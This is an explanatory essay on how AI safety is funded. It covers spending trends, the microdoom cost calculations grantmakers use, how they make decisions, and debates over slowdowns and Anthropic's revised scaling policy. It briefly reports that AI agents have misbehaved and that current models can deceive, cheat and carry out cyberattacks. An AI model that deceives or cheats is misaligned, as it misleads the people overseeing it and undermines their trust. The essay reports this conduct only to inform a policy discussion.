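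Some funders support both work meant to remove risk and work meant to reduce it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme with the aim of mathematical guarantees, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology also lists the agency as a backer of the Alignment Project. Zaremba has been using a memoir about the eradication of smallpox as a guidebook, according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. But in his essay, he compares AI resilience to fire safety, where hydrants, building codes and fire departments reduced the danger in layers. He calls resilience "a permanent discipline", which suggests he doesn't expect to eliminate the risk.

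A project that aims for a guarantee is also a partial measure when someone funds it. Suppose a guarantee would remove a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the research has a 20% chance of succeeding, and real AI systems then have a 50% chance of satisfying its assumptions, the expected reduction is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 percentage point, the same as for the hypothetical Programme A. A funder could reasonably choose either, but the word "guarantee" might make the project seem more certain than it is.

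RESI's founders think research on guarantees can be useful without succeeding completely. They expect it to produce definitions, partial mechanisms and impossibility proofs along the way that help with current systems. If they are right, a small grant for this research has some value even if nobody ever funds the rest; otherwise, it may be worth little unless the research is finished.

### Why spending might be low

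Low spending could have several explanations besides a sense of futility. One is that most of the harm would fall on people who don't decide what to spend. Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, only $1 million of which would fall on the company. The company has a financial reason not to fund the measure, and it would have the same reason if the measure eliminated the risk entirely.

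If funders hold back because they would rather leave the cost to others, the money should come mainly from governments and charities, and companies should pay more when they share the cost. The funding record partly fits. Canada and Germany are splitting the cost of LawZero, and the Alignment Project pools money from governments and rival companies. But the incentive to leave the cost to others was just as strong in 2024 as in 2026, so it can't explain why spending has risen, though it may help explain why spending is still low.

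Competition gives companies another reason to spend less on safety, because a company that moves researchers and computing power into safety may fall behind its rivals. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that this competition could make safety harder to prioritise. If so, companies are likely to underspend most on work that would slow their own releases, and to be more willing to fund outside research whose results every developer can use.

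OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is that kind of spending. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the company will have no influence over which projects the fund selects. The $7.5 million is too small to weaken OpenAI much against its rivals, but a company that only wanted good publicity might do the same. A proper test would need the companies' internal safety budgets, including how they changed when a competitor caught up. Competition doesn't directly affect charities, so it can't explain why charitable funding was low.

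Some people doubt that the risk is real or close. If that doubt explains low funding, spending should be low on partial and complete measures alike, then rise when new evidence changes people's minds. Coefficient Giving cites such a change as a reason for its own growth, saying that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Berger writes in his 2025 letter that he at first doubted that AI safety was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that continued rapid progress now looks to him like the default.

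The timing of other awards fits too. LawZero's award came soon after several researchers at large AI developers warned that AI could kill everyone, and Nvidia's pledge followed disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI about AI agents misbehaving. However, public alarm also gives governments and companies a reason to be seen acting, even if they haven't changed their minds about the danger.

A shortage of people could keep spending low even if funders have the money and believe in the risk. Funders would then have unspent money, face strong competition for staff, and prefer large grants that take little staff time per dollar. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also has to recruit grantmakers who could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies.

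There is good evidence that the way grants were administered held back some funding. In early 2025, the technical safety team published a list of research directions, invited proposals and changed how it approved grants. Its giving more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. By 2026, most grants needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The grantmaker approved $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after their first conversation.

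Those changes also show that the limit was partly a choice. A funder can spend faster by checking less or by giving more to organisations it already knows, so a shortage of grantmakers explains low spending only if the funder won't relax its standards. Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones.

People might also mistake the shortage of grantmakers' time for a preference for grand solutions. A grantmaker with little time can more easily commit $160 million to one ambitious organisation than divide it among 200 small projects, and ambitious organisations are more likely to promise to solve the whole problem.

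### Whether the rise fits perceived futility

The sixfold increase since 2024 suggests that funders see value in partial measures, since most of the danger remains and nobody has found a complete fix. Growth in the money available can explain only part of the increase, at most. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion, but its AI safety commitments more than doubled, rising from roughly a quarter of the total to roughly a third. The rest includes global health programmes, which offer donors much more certainty that their money has saved someone.

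The increase in spending is strong evidence that funders don't dismiss safety measures as futile based on the share of the risk they remove. Funders who judged measures that way would probably have cut back as AI came to seem more dangerous.

A record of rising grants can't rule out a milder bias against partial risk reductions. Suppose a funder values these reductions at 70% of their expected value, about the discount that Prelec's formula implies for medium-sized risks. It would still give more as AI came to seem more dangerous and safety research more productive, but less than an unbiased funder at every stage.

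Doubts about whether the research would work also seem to have mattered. Coefficient Giving says its team concluded in early 2025 that better AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable, and that the main obstacles were now money and talent rather than a lack of useful research approaches. Psychologists would say the funder's belief in response efficacy had increased. If it gave less before then because it expected less from the research, a judgement about expected value would explain the lower funding without any bias against partial measures.

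These spending totals cover only funders who decided to give. Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously, so it is unlikely to include people who think the work is hopeless. A rich donor who privately decided that AI risk was unsolvable, and so gave nothing, would not appear in the totals.

### Money that depends on two stock market listings

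AI safety may soon have many more potential donors, because AI companies' employees and early investors have become very rich. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what he says the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) explains in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares on the stock market. As of 4 September 2026, both listings were only planned.

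The $40 billion would also be spread across every cause, including universities and hospitals. If donors gave a tenth of it to AI safety, that would be $4 billion a year, nearly three times the outside funding recorded for 2026. Even combined with that outside funding, it would be less than 2% of Jones's 1% benchmark. If donors gave a third, the share Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, AI safety would receive about $13 billion a year.

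Coefficient Giving is already preparing for this money. New organisations need time to hire and plan, so it argues that a dollar they receive now is worth more than one they receive in two years. That is a reason to fund them before the listings, but if the listings are delayed or raise less than expected, organisations that expanded in anticipation may have to shrink.

Stan points out that safety funding would also come to depend on the success of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. The OpenAI Foundation already has this problem, because its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. If AI progress slowed and share prices fell, there might be less money for safety but also less need for it. A serious accident would be worse, because it could wipe out much of the money just as people became convinced that the danger was real.

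## How funders estimate the value of a partial reduction

AI safety funders now have over a billion dollars a year to divide among projects that each remove a small part of the risk. In principle, a short calculation could rank those projects. Researchers and donors have published attempts since 2021, but their estimates of what the same reduction in risk would cost range from a few million dollars to tens of billions. Professional grantmakers mostly rely on judgement and use calculations only for smaller questions.

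### Risk removed per dollar

A project's expected reduction in risk per dollar is

(risk × fraction of the risk removed if the project works × chance that it works) ÷ cost.

Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of working. If it works, it will remove 0.5% of a 10% risk of existential catastrophe.

1. Success would lower the risk by 0.005 × 10% = 0.05 percentage points, or 5 basis points.
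2. The chance of success is 20%, so the expected reduction is 0.2 × 5 = 1 basis point.
3. The project therefore costs $10 million per basis point.

Some researchers use a smaller unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. There are 100 microdooms in a basis point, so this project costs $100,000 per microdoom. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, one microdoom prevents 8,000 expected deaths, at $12.50 each. The best global health charities spend about 400 times as much per death prevented.

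This calculation doesn't use the 9.99% risk that remains. All three inputs on the top line are guesses. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true cost could be anywhere from about $370,000 to $270 million per basis point.

The formula also leaves out the chance of doing harm. If the same project has a 10% chance of raising the risk by 5 basis points, its expected reduction falls from 1 basis point to 0.5.

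Funders also have to divide credit with the people who do the work. Suppose the project needs both a funder and a research team, and neither could find a substitute for the other. Each can truthfully say that the project would not have happened without them, so if both claim full credit, they claim 200 microdooms for a project that achieved 100. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this double counting by averaging what each party adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here each gets 50, so a funder that claims all 100 will overestimate its risk reduction per dollar by a factor of two.

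### What a basis point is worth

In 2021, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, asked how much a donor should pay to lower existential risk by one basis point. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a post written some years before its publication, collects several answers, along with a figure from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving):

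| Who gave the figure | Dollars per basis point | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Linch, a forum user | $100 million to $1 billion | Gut feeling about the grants available |
| Khorton, another user | $3.5 billion | The lives of people now alive, at $5,000 each |
| Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | A price that would still beat global development work |
| The post's author | Over $70 billion | $5,000 a year for every person, with later years discounted by 5% |

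Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate what a reduction is worth from what it should cost. Khorton's figure of $3.5 billion is 0.01% of 7 billion people, or 700,000 expected lives, multiplied by $5,000 per life. At that price, a donor who cares only about people now alive would do equally well by giving to a global health charity. The post illustrates the difference between worth and cost with headphones. Good ones were worth at least $6,000 to the author, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be a mistake. Similarly, a donor shouldn't pay $3.5 billion for a basis point of risk reduction if somebody else can supply one for $100 million.

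Linch's range is therefore the only one in the table meant for choosing between projects that reduce existential risk. Linch later called it off the cuff and worried that others would base large decisions on it. Another contributor to the thread got a similar range, $34 million to $340 million, by working backwards from a published opinion that one fund's grants do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants, but warned that this was the wrong way to find the answer. The agreement between the two ranges is weak evidence, because people in a small community may have formed their impressions by talking to one another.

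Even a correct price would be hard to apply to most grants, because nobody can tell whether a project reduces risk by the required amount or by a hundredth of it. At $100 million per basis point, a $100,000 grant has to lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announces a round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, which would have to lower it by between 1 in 200 million and 1 in 20 million.

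Governments can justify paying much higher prices than donors can. The measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend to the United States cost up to $40 billion per basis point of risk reduction, which would be very poor value at Linch's prices.

### Microdooms per career

Some forum users tried to estimate how many microdooms a person averts by working in AI safety. One set of simple models, from when about 350 people worked in the field, gives these results:

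| Model | Main assumption | Microdooms per career |
|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | Growing from 350 to 10,000 people would remove 10 percentage points of risk | 10 |
| Diminishing returns | 100,000 people would remove 20 points, and each extra person adds less than the last | 49 |
| Unequal talent | The 350 people remove 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 31 for the median person, 269 at the 90th percentile |

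The linear model divides a reduction of ten percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, among 9,650 new people, which gives about 10 each. In the unequal-talent model, the average is 100,000 ÷ 350, or about 286. This is higher than the figure for someone at the 90th percentile because a few people account for nearly all of the reduction. A funder who can recognise those few in advance gets far more risk reduction for the same salary than one who hires a typical researcher.

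In the diminishing-returns model, the reduction in risk grows with the logarithm of the workforce. The simplest such curve gives a reduction of 20 × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000) percentage points for n people, which matches the published result. Few people in the field would claim, as this curve implies, that the first 350 people had already removed about 10 points, half of what 100,000 people could achieve. On the same curve, an extra career is worth only about 5 microdooms once the workforce reaches 3,500, so the estimate would be badly out of date after a few years of growth.

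All three models assume that the field can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* assumes that the AI safety community has removed between 0.01 and 2 points. If the 350 people removed 0.1 points instead of 10, the average career would be worth 3 microdooms instead of 286. The models help show how growth and talent affect the value of one more person, but the size of their estimates depends almost entirely on an opinion about how much risk the whole field can remove.

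Microdooms measure total existential risk, so they also depend on what happens after the danger from AI has passed. Two people might agree on how much safer a project will make this decade, but if one of them expects other deadly risks to continue for centuries, as in Thorstad's simplest model, that person should credit the project with fewer microdooms.

In its 2023 model of programmes that bring people into the field, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, measured output in quality-adjusted research years instead of probabilities of extinction. A year of work counts for more if the researcher is more capable or the topic more relevant. A funder can use that unit to compare a student course with a workshop for professors, but not to compare a workshop with a campaign for new laws, unless the funder also decides how many research years a law is worth.

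### A floor, a ceiling and a wide gap

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ten ways of estimating whether a grant is worthwhile and rejects four of them. Randomised trials are impossible because nobody can run many copies of the world and fund a project in only half of them. Shapley values would need even more copies. Natural experiments are unlikely to work because most kinds of project have been tried only a few times, although a fellowship could compare applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. The paper also rejects scoring rubrics, since a project with twice the score may not do twice as much good. Its author is reluctant to copy other funders, who may have their own odd constraints.

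The author recommends estimating intermediate results, such as research papers or engagement with policymakers, and checking whether a project is obviously good or bad. The author also accepts expert intuition "in moderation", but gives only a "maybe" to estimating risk reduction directly, because people may end up not believing their own estimates.

To catch the obvious cases, the author proposes two thresholds:

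- **A floor of about $5.4 million per basis point.** Donors who want to reduce existential risk would be delighted to spend all their money and bring the risk to zero, so they should accept any project at least as cheap as that. For example, donors with $5.4 billion and a 10% risk (1,000 basis points) would get this figure.
- **A ceiling of about $3 billion per basis point.** The author imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and takes the risk from 100% to zero. If a project costs more per basis point than that, its approach couldn't solve the problem even with all of humanity's help.

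Both figures are very uncertain. The author's range is $1.5 million to $13 million for the floor and $400 million to $23 billion for the ceiling. The floor also rises with the money available, to $54 million if donors become ten times richer and the risk is unchanged.

The ceiling is more than 500 times the floor, and both Linch's whole range and the likely cost of ordinary AI safety research lie between them. The author estimates that cost from the size of the community, how long its members have worked, what they cost per year and how much risk they have removed. The estimates range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. Using the geometric midpoint of each input's range gives a little under $60 million, so a funder applying these thresholds would neither accept nor reject the research automatically.

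SoGive, the organisation that commissioned the work, thought that the community might be smaller and have removed more risk than estimated, but also that each person might cost more. The author worried more fundamentally that the community's effect may have been negative. People close to it helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success then attracted less careful competitors. If safety advocates sped up the development of dangerous AI, the estimate would be wrong even if its figures for salaries and careers were accurate.

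### Exchange rates between accomplishments

Another approach is to ask experienced people how much they value one result compared with another. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (probably 2024). He used 50 of the 61 responses he got from readers with experience in AI alignment, and dropped the rest mostly because they failed a comprehension question.

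Alexander measured value in units of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. He also asked how many of these researchers would be as valuable as giving $1 million to a smart grantmaker with good values. The median answer implied that each researcher was worth $125,000, but individual answers varied widely and he warned against relying on this figure.

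If a career averts 10 microdooms, the lowest estimate from the microdoom models, and a new researcher is worth $125,000, the price is $12,500 per microdoom, or $1.25 million per basis point. Including the researcher's salary, at $100,000 a year for ten years, raises the price to about $11 million per basis point, still only a ninth of the bottom of Linch's range. People in the same community therefore seem to value the same reduction in risk very differently depending on whether the question is about researchers or probabilities.

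Even with an agreed exchange rate, funders can disagree about what their money buys. Someone with inside knowledge of MATS commented that $100,000 was four to five times what it cost to add one person to a cohort. Another commenter pointed out two reasons an extra place may be less of a bargain than this suggests: the extra person would usually be weaker than the typical graduate, and other institutions had already paid for much of the person's earlier training. The first commenter replied that an extra place sometimes allows the programme to support another mentor, who looks for a different kind of student.

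The most disputed answer was about government. The median value given for improving US AI policy by "5 percentage points" was about 65 researchers, or $8.1 million. One critic called this far too low for a country that can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Someone else partly defended the figure, arguing that the best AI think tanks ask for $2 million to $5 million and seem influential, so a good grantmaker with $8 million might improve policy that much.

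But the respondents may not have been valuing the same thing. Suppose the government's competence on AI risk scores 2 out of 100. A relative improvement of 5% would raise it to 2.1, while an absolute improvement of 5 points would raise it to 7, a change fifty times as large. One commenter read the question in the relative sense and thought that 32.5 good video explainers, which the median respondents valued as much as the improvement, would probably achieve more. Alexander had given a definition, but even the person who quoted it back called it poorly defined. The survey therefore can't show whether these people undervalue policy work.

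In October 2026, Alexander was collecting answers to a larger survey that asks people to put values on about 80 AI safety accomplishments. He also wanted respondents to predict his own answers, so he could separate real differences in outlook from randomness in how people pick numbers. He hopes to model parts of AI grantmaking and perhaps automate them one day.

### How grantmakers decide now

Coefficient Giving does use explicit calculations outside AI. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) includes one by Dylan Matthews, a Coefficient Giving employee, about the Jones Act, an American law that restricts shipping between US ports. The global health and wellbeing teams want each dollar they spend to produce at least 1,000 times as much benefit as their standard unit, a bar they call 1,000x. Matthews concludes that they would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of getting the Act repealed ten years early,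 which implies they value the early repeal at $170 billion (1% of $170 billion is 1,000 times $1.7 million). The formula treats this very partial measure like any other, even though the law would stay in place in 99 cases out of 100.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives Coefficient Giving's bar as 2,000x, where 1x is the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If we value a life at $10 million in those units, as American regulators roughly do, the bar is $5,000 per death prevented. A basis point of extinction risk, or 800,000 expected deaths, would then be worth $4 billion. The $10 million project at the start of this section would clear the bar by a factor of 400, and almost any project with a remotely hopeful estimate would also pass, so the bar would not help funders choose among applicants.

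That may be one reason AI safety grantmakers calculate less than their colleagues. According to 80,000 Hours, they usually combine personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants. They still use rough calculations for narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass Congress. Then they judge the applicants, and usually need a senior colleague's approval.

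Funders sometimes investigate grants only briefly. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many small projects, used to spend about an hour on each grant, according to *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor to AI safety. He spent much longer than the required hours but still couldn't seriously investigate every exciting application, so he found substantial reliance on heuristics "inevitable".

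Because there are so few grantmakers, time spent investigating one grant delays others. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is at least $15,000 an hour, so spending ten more hours on a $50,000 application would delay about $150,000 of other grants. Checking a small grant carefully can delay more money than the grant provides, even if the extra checks would improve the decision.

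Most of the questions grantmakers face are about people. *What's wrong with grantmaking* includes whether the applicant is the right person for the project, how competent they are and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff, but who has since taken anger management training. A grantmaker has to decide how much that history should count, and a table of microdooms doesn't help with that decision.

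These questions are not about how much danger will remain, so they leave little room for a feeling of futility. There are exceptions. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* calls for technical work ambitious enough to apply to strongly superintelligent systems. A safeguard that works only on today's models could fail that test even if it prevented a lot of harm. But the strategy also holds that an unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. On that view, a safeguard that superintelligence could defeat removes almost none of the risk that matters, so the formula is enough to explain rejecting it, without any bias against partial measures.

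Some new platforms try to spread judgement among more people. Lightcone Commons shows funders evaluators' recommendations before they commit money, and funders who like the same project share its cost in proportion to what they are giving that round. Its founders say there are very few reliable signs of a good grant, and even fewer that applicants can't game. A single evaluator can recommend any organisation in the world, which could help an unusual project that a committee would reject, but one person's mistake can also attract money. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders allocate to them, which gives them a reason to recommend what funders will like.

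In autumn 2026, grantmakers were also asking how much money would be available. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, and would have guessed higher themselves. For a fund that held only shares in these companies, a 10% chance of losing 80% would reduce the expected budget by only 8%.

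It is harder to estimate what a dollar would be worth after a crash. Another commenter thought the losses might not matter, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had slowed down. Chen replied that if the government shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's AI, the danger would be just as great and much of the money would be gone. A funder who expects a crash that comes with an AI slowdown can keep its shares, while one who fears the kind Chen described should sell some of them or make grants sooner. Anthropic has since gone public, which was one of the two stock market listings that Stan described as conditions for the new wave of giving.

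### Why a high estimate deserves a discount

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally, even unbiased ones. Because every estimate contains some error, a donor who picks the project with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose value has been overestimated. He proposed combining the estimate with a prior, meaning what the donor would expect from such a project before seeing the calculation.

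Suppose that projects of a certain type have an average value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a new one has a value of 10, with a standard error of 3. If both follow a bell curve, the donor should weight each figure by one divided by the square of its spread:

1. The prior value of 0 gets a weight of 1 ÷ 1² = 1.
2. The estimate of 10 gets a weight of 1 ÷ 3² = 1/9.
3. The weighted average is (1 × 0 + 1/9 × 10) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 1.

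An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 3 therefore justifies a belief of only 1. With a standard error of 1, it would justify a belief of 5. An estimate of 100 with a standard error of 30, which is proportionally as uncertain as the first, justifies a belief of only about 0.11. Under these assumptions, making a vague claim ten times bigger makes it less persuasive. This is a serious problem for microdoom estimates, which combine enormous stakes with inputs that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

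The discount is severe because it assumes a bell curve, under which a project ten standard deviations above average is practically impossible. That assumption may be wrong for research, where a few people can produce most of the value. Suppose instead that the values of projects vary by multiples, so that one standard deviation above the typical project means 10 times as good, and two means 100 times. If an estimate then puts a project at 1,000 times the typical value, with an error of one standard deviation, the best guess is halfway between the two on this scale, or about 32 times the typical value. The discount is still large, but the project remains an excellent choice, and a higher estimate now always leads to a higher best guess.

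GiveWell can base its prior on many trials of health programmes, but an AI safety funder has no record of how much risk earlier projects removed, so its prior is a matter of opinion. A funder who thinks that most safety research achieves nothing will discount every new proposal heavily, while one who believes in rare, huge successes will discount it much less. Both can use Karnofsky's method to apply their beliefs consistently, but they can't use it to settle who is right.

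The discount funders apply to an estimate depends on the quality of the evidence, not on how much risk remains. A programme that promises to eliminate a danger should be discounted just as much if its estimate is equally uncertain. But the evidence for partial measures against AI catastrophe is especially poor, so a careful funder may give to malaria prevention instead, and outsiders may mistake this for a belief that AI safety is futile.

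### Formulas and expert judgement

William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgement with statistical rules or other fixed procedures. The studies covered predictions about human health and behaviour, such as medical diagnoses and students' performance. The fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

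More experienced experts did no better compared with the formulas. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from clinical interviews. This should worry grantmakers who rely on conversations with applicants, because an impressive conversation can make them overlook a poor record.

However, the formulas in those studies were based on known outcomes. To predict which patients will relapse, a statistician finds out which earlier patients relapsed, calculates which facts about them were good predictors, and can then test the rule on new patients. AI safety funders have no comparable record of which grants prevented extinction. The numbers in a microdoom calculation come from the same experts whose judgement the formula is supposed to replace, so Grove and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect that multiplying the experts' guesses will be more accurate than asking them for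 one overall opinion.

Writing the guesses down can still help. If one grantmaker thinks a project has a 50% chance of working and another says 5%, they can discuss those estimates instead of whether the project feels promising. A formula also keeps a funder from treating the same percentage point differently in two applications. However, grantmakers using intuition may notice problems that a formula omits, such as a dishonest team or an incoherent plan. A sensible compromise is to break a decision into parts, using formulas for those with known outcomes and judgement for the rest.

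Funders could collect more data on outcomes. A fund could score applicants on a few fixed questions before meeting them, then check after two years whether they finished their projects and whether anyone used the results. With a few hundred grants, it could test whether the scores predicted success better than its staff's judgments did. Grove and colleagues' findings would apply fairly well to that comparison, though it would measure completed projects rather than catastrophes prevented.

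*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes a similar, forward-looking test. For each project, forecasters estimate the chance that a named outside actor will take a costly, publicly documented action by the end of 2028 that stakes something on the project's work. The same question suits most AI safety proposals, so a donor can compare them on one scale and later check which forecasts were right. But the test would miss research that a company adopts without telling anyone, and a project could score well by persuading a powerful organisation to rely on a safeguard that doesn't work.

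## Reasons that developers, governments and critics give

AI companies and governments also decide which partial measures to fund, and in 2026 they and their critics argued publicly about those decisions. Opponents of a measure usually gave one of three reasons: it is too weak to change anything, it moves the danger somewhere else, or it encourages people to take bigger risks. Opponents who gave these reasons were arguing that the measure reduces risk less than it appears to, not that a real reduction is worthless because some risk remains.

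### Slowing the car or stopping it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the threshold objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. In their view, developers can't choose a system's goals precisely because they train it instead of designing it part by part, and nobody would get a second attempt after a serious failure. They conclude that only an international ban on building superintelligence would prevent this outcome, even if filters improved or companies took more care.

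The argument has redirected some money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, spent most of its history on technical alignment research. In January 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now asks donors to support its public campaigning and its work on the terms of an international halt.

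Donors who fund efforts to get a ban are also funding a partial measure, like funders of research on guarantees, because a grant can only make a ban somewhat more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with other safety advocates that measures with a small chance of success are worth funding, but disagree about which ones.

Much of the recent argument is about slowing AI development rather than stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He says that slowing to 50 km/h isn't enough and that the driver has to stop.

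Slowing down could save a driver who will see the edge shortly before reaching it, but not one who won't see it at all. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h needs less than a third of the distance to stop that it needs at 90.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in AI development would now be useful because today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and researchers can learn from their failures. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes alignment research could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave researchers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

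The measures on offer buy much less than a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly better model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the delay if developers applied the waiting period throughout the rapid progress it expects:

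| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for new advanced models by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The estimates are very uncertain, but even the 90-day rule would provide less than half of the shorter period Amodei hoped for. Lifland also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

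Two weeks of safety work could still help, just as a small grant can when nobody knows the funding threshold. If the research needed anything up to 20 more years, with every length equally likely, those two weeks would raise the chance of finishing it by about 0.2 percentage points.

People who hold something like the threshold view often support partial measures and ask for more. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, but he also supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and outside evaluators working inside companies. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi dismisses gradually improving alignment and monitoring as no plan at all. But in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he writes that OpenAI's safety proposals would be "miles ahead of where we are today", though he doesn't know whether they would be enough.

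The two approaches conflict when a campaign to stop AI makes the partial measures less likely to work. Zvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* describes a dispute over whether safety-minded companies should stop building AI even if nobody else does, and whether their employees should quit. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He worries that if the careful people leave, the remaining developers will be less able to survive without a pause. Zvi disagrees and argues that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

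Some invented numbers illustrate what they would have to settle. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if there is a global pause, and a mixed strategy has a 10% chance of achieving one. Campaigning for companies to stop immediately raises the chance of a pause to 20%, but cuts humanity's chance of surviving without a pause by a quarter.

| Chance of surviving without a pause, under the mixed strategy | Overall survival with the mixed strategy | Overall survival with the campaign to stop |
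|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 42% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 21% |

People maximising the same expected value should protect partial measures if they think the measures give humanity a fair chance, but risk them for a better chance of a pause if they think the measures are nearly hopeless.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It could be self-fulfilling if it discouraged work that would have succeeded. The idea is more extreme than the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that a ban could prevent the catastrophe and are asking people to work for one.

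### When rivals keep going

Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise because of the displacement objection, that one company's caution moves the risk to its competitors. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching a level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

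GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, in which catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does and a company that slows down alone falls behind. In the strongest version of this argument, less careful companies then set the pace, and the company that paused loses the money and influence it could have used to make the others safer.

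A pause by one company can reduce total risk even if its competitors benefit, as long as their extra work adds less risk than the pause removes. If the pause removes 2 percentage points of risk from the company's models and its rivals' extra work adds 1.5 points, the total falls by 0.5 points. If the rivals add 2 points, the total stays the same, and if they add more, it rises.

A leading company can also slow down somewhat before anyone overtakes it. If its nearest rival is three months behind, a three-month pause delays the most advanced AI by about three months. Extending the pause to a year adds little further delay, because the rival then takes the lead. Similarly, Lifland thinks the United States' lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown that safety requires, so he wants an international agreement.

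A company can limit displacement by making its restraint conditional. In September 2026, when Anthropic had the strongest model, Zvi suggested that it hold back new versions of its most capable models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. By contrast, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. If every developer had that rule, one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

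Critics of Anthropic's change questioned whether its promises could be relied on. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A LessWrong commenter on the same post thought it would be odd to read an earlier promise to delay AI "if needed" as having an unstated exception for when competitors carried on.

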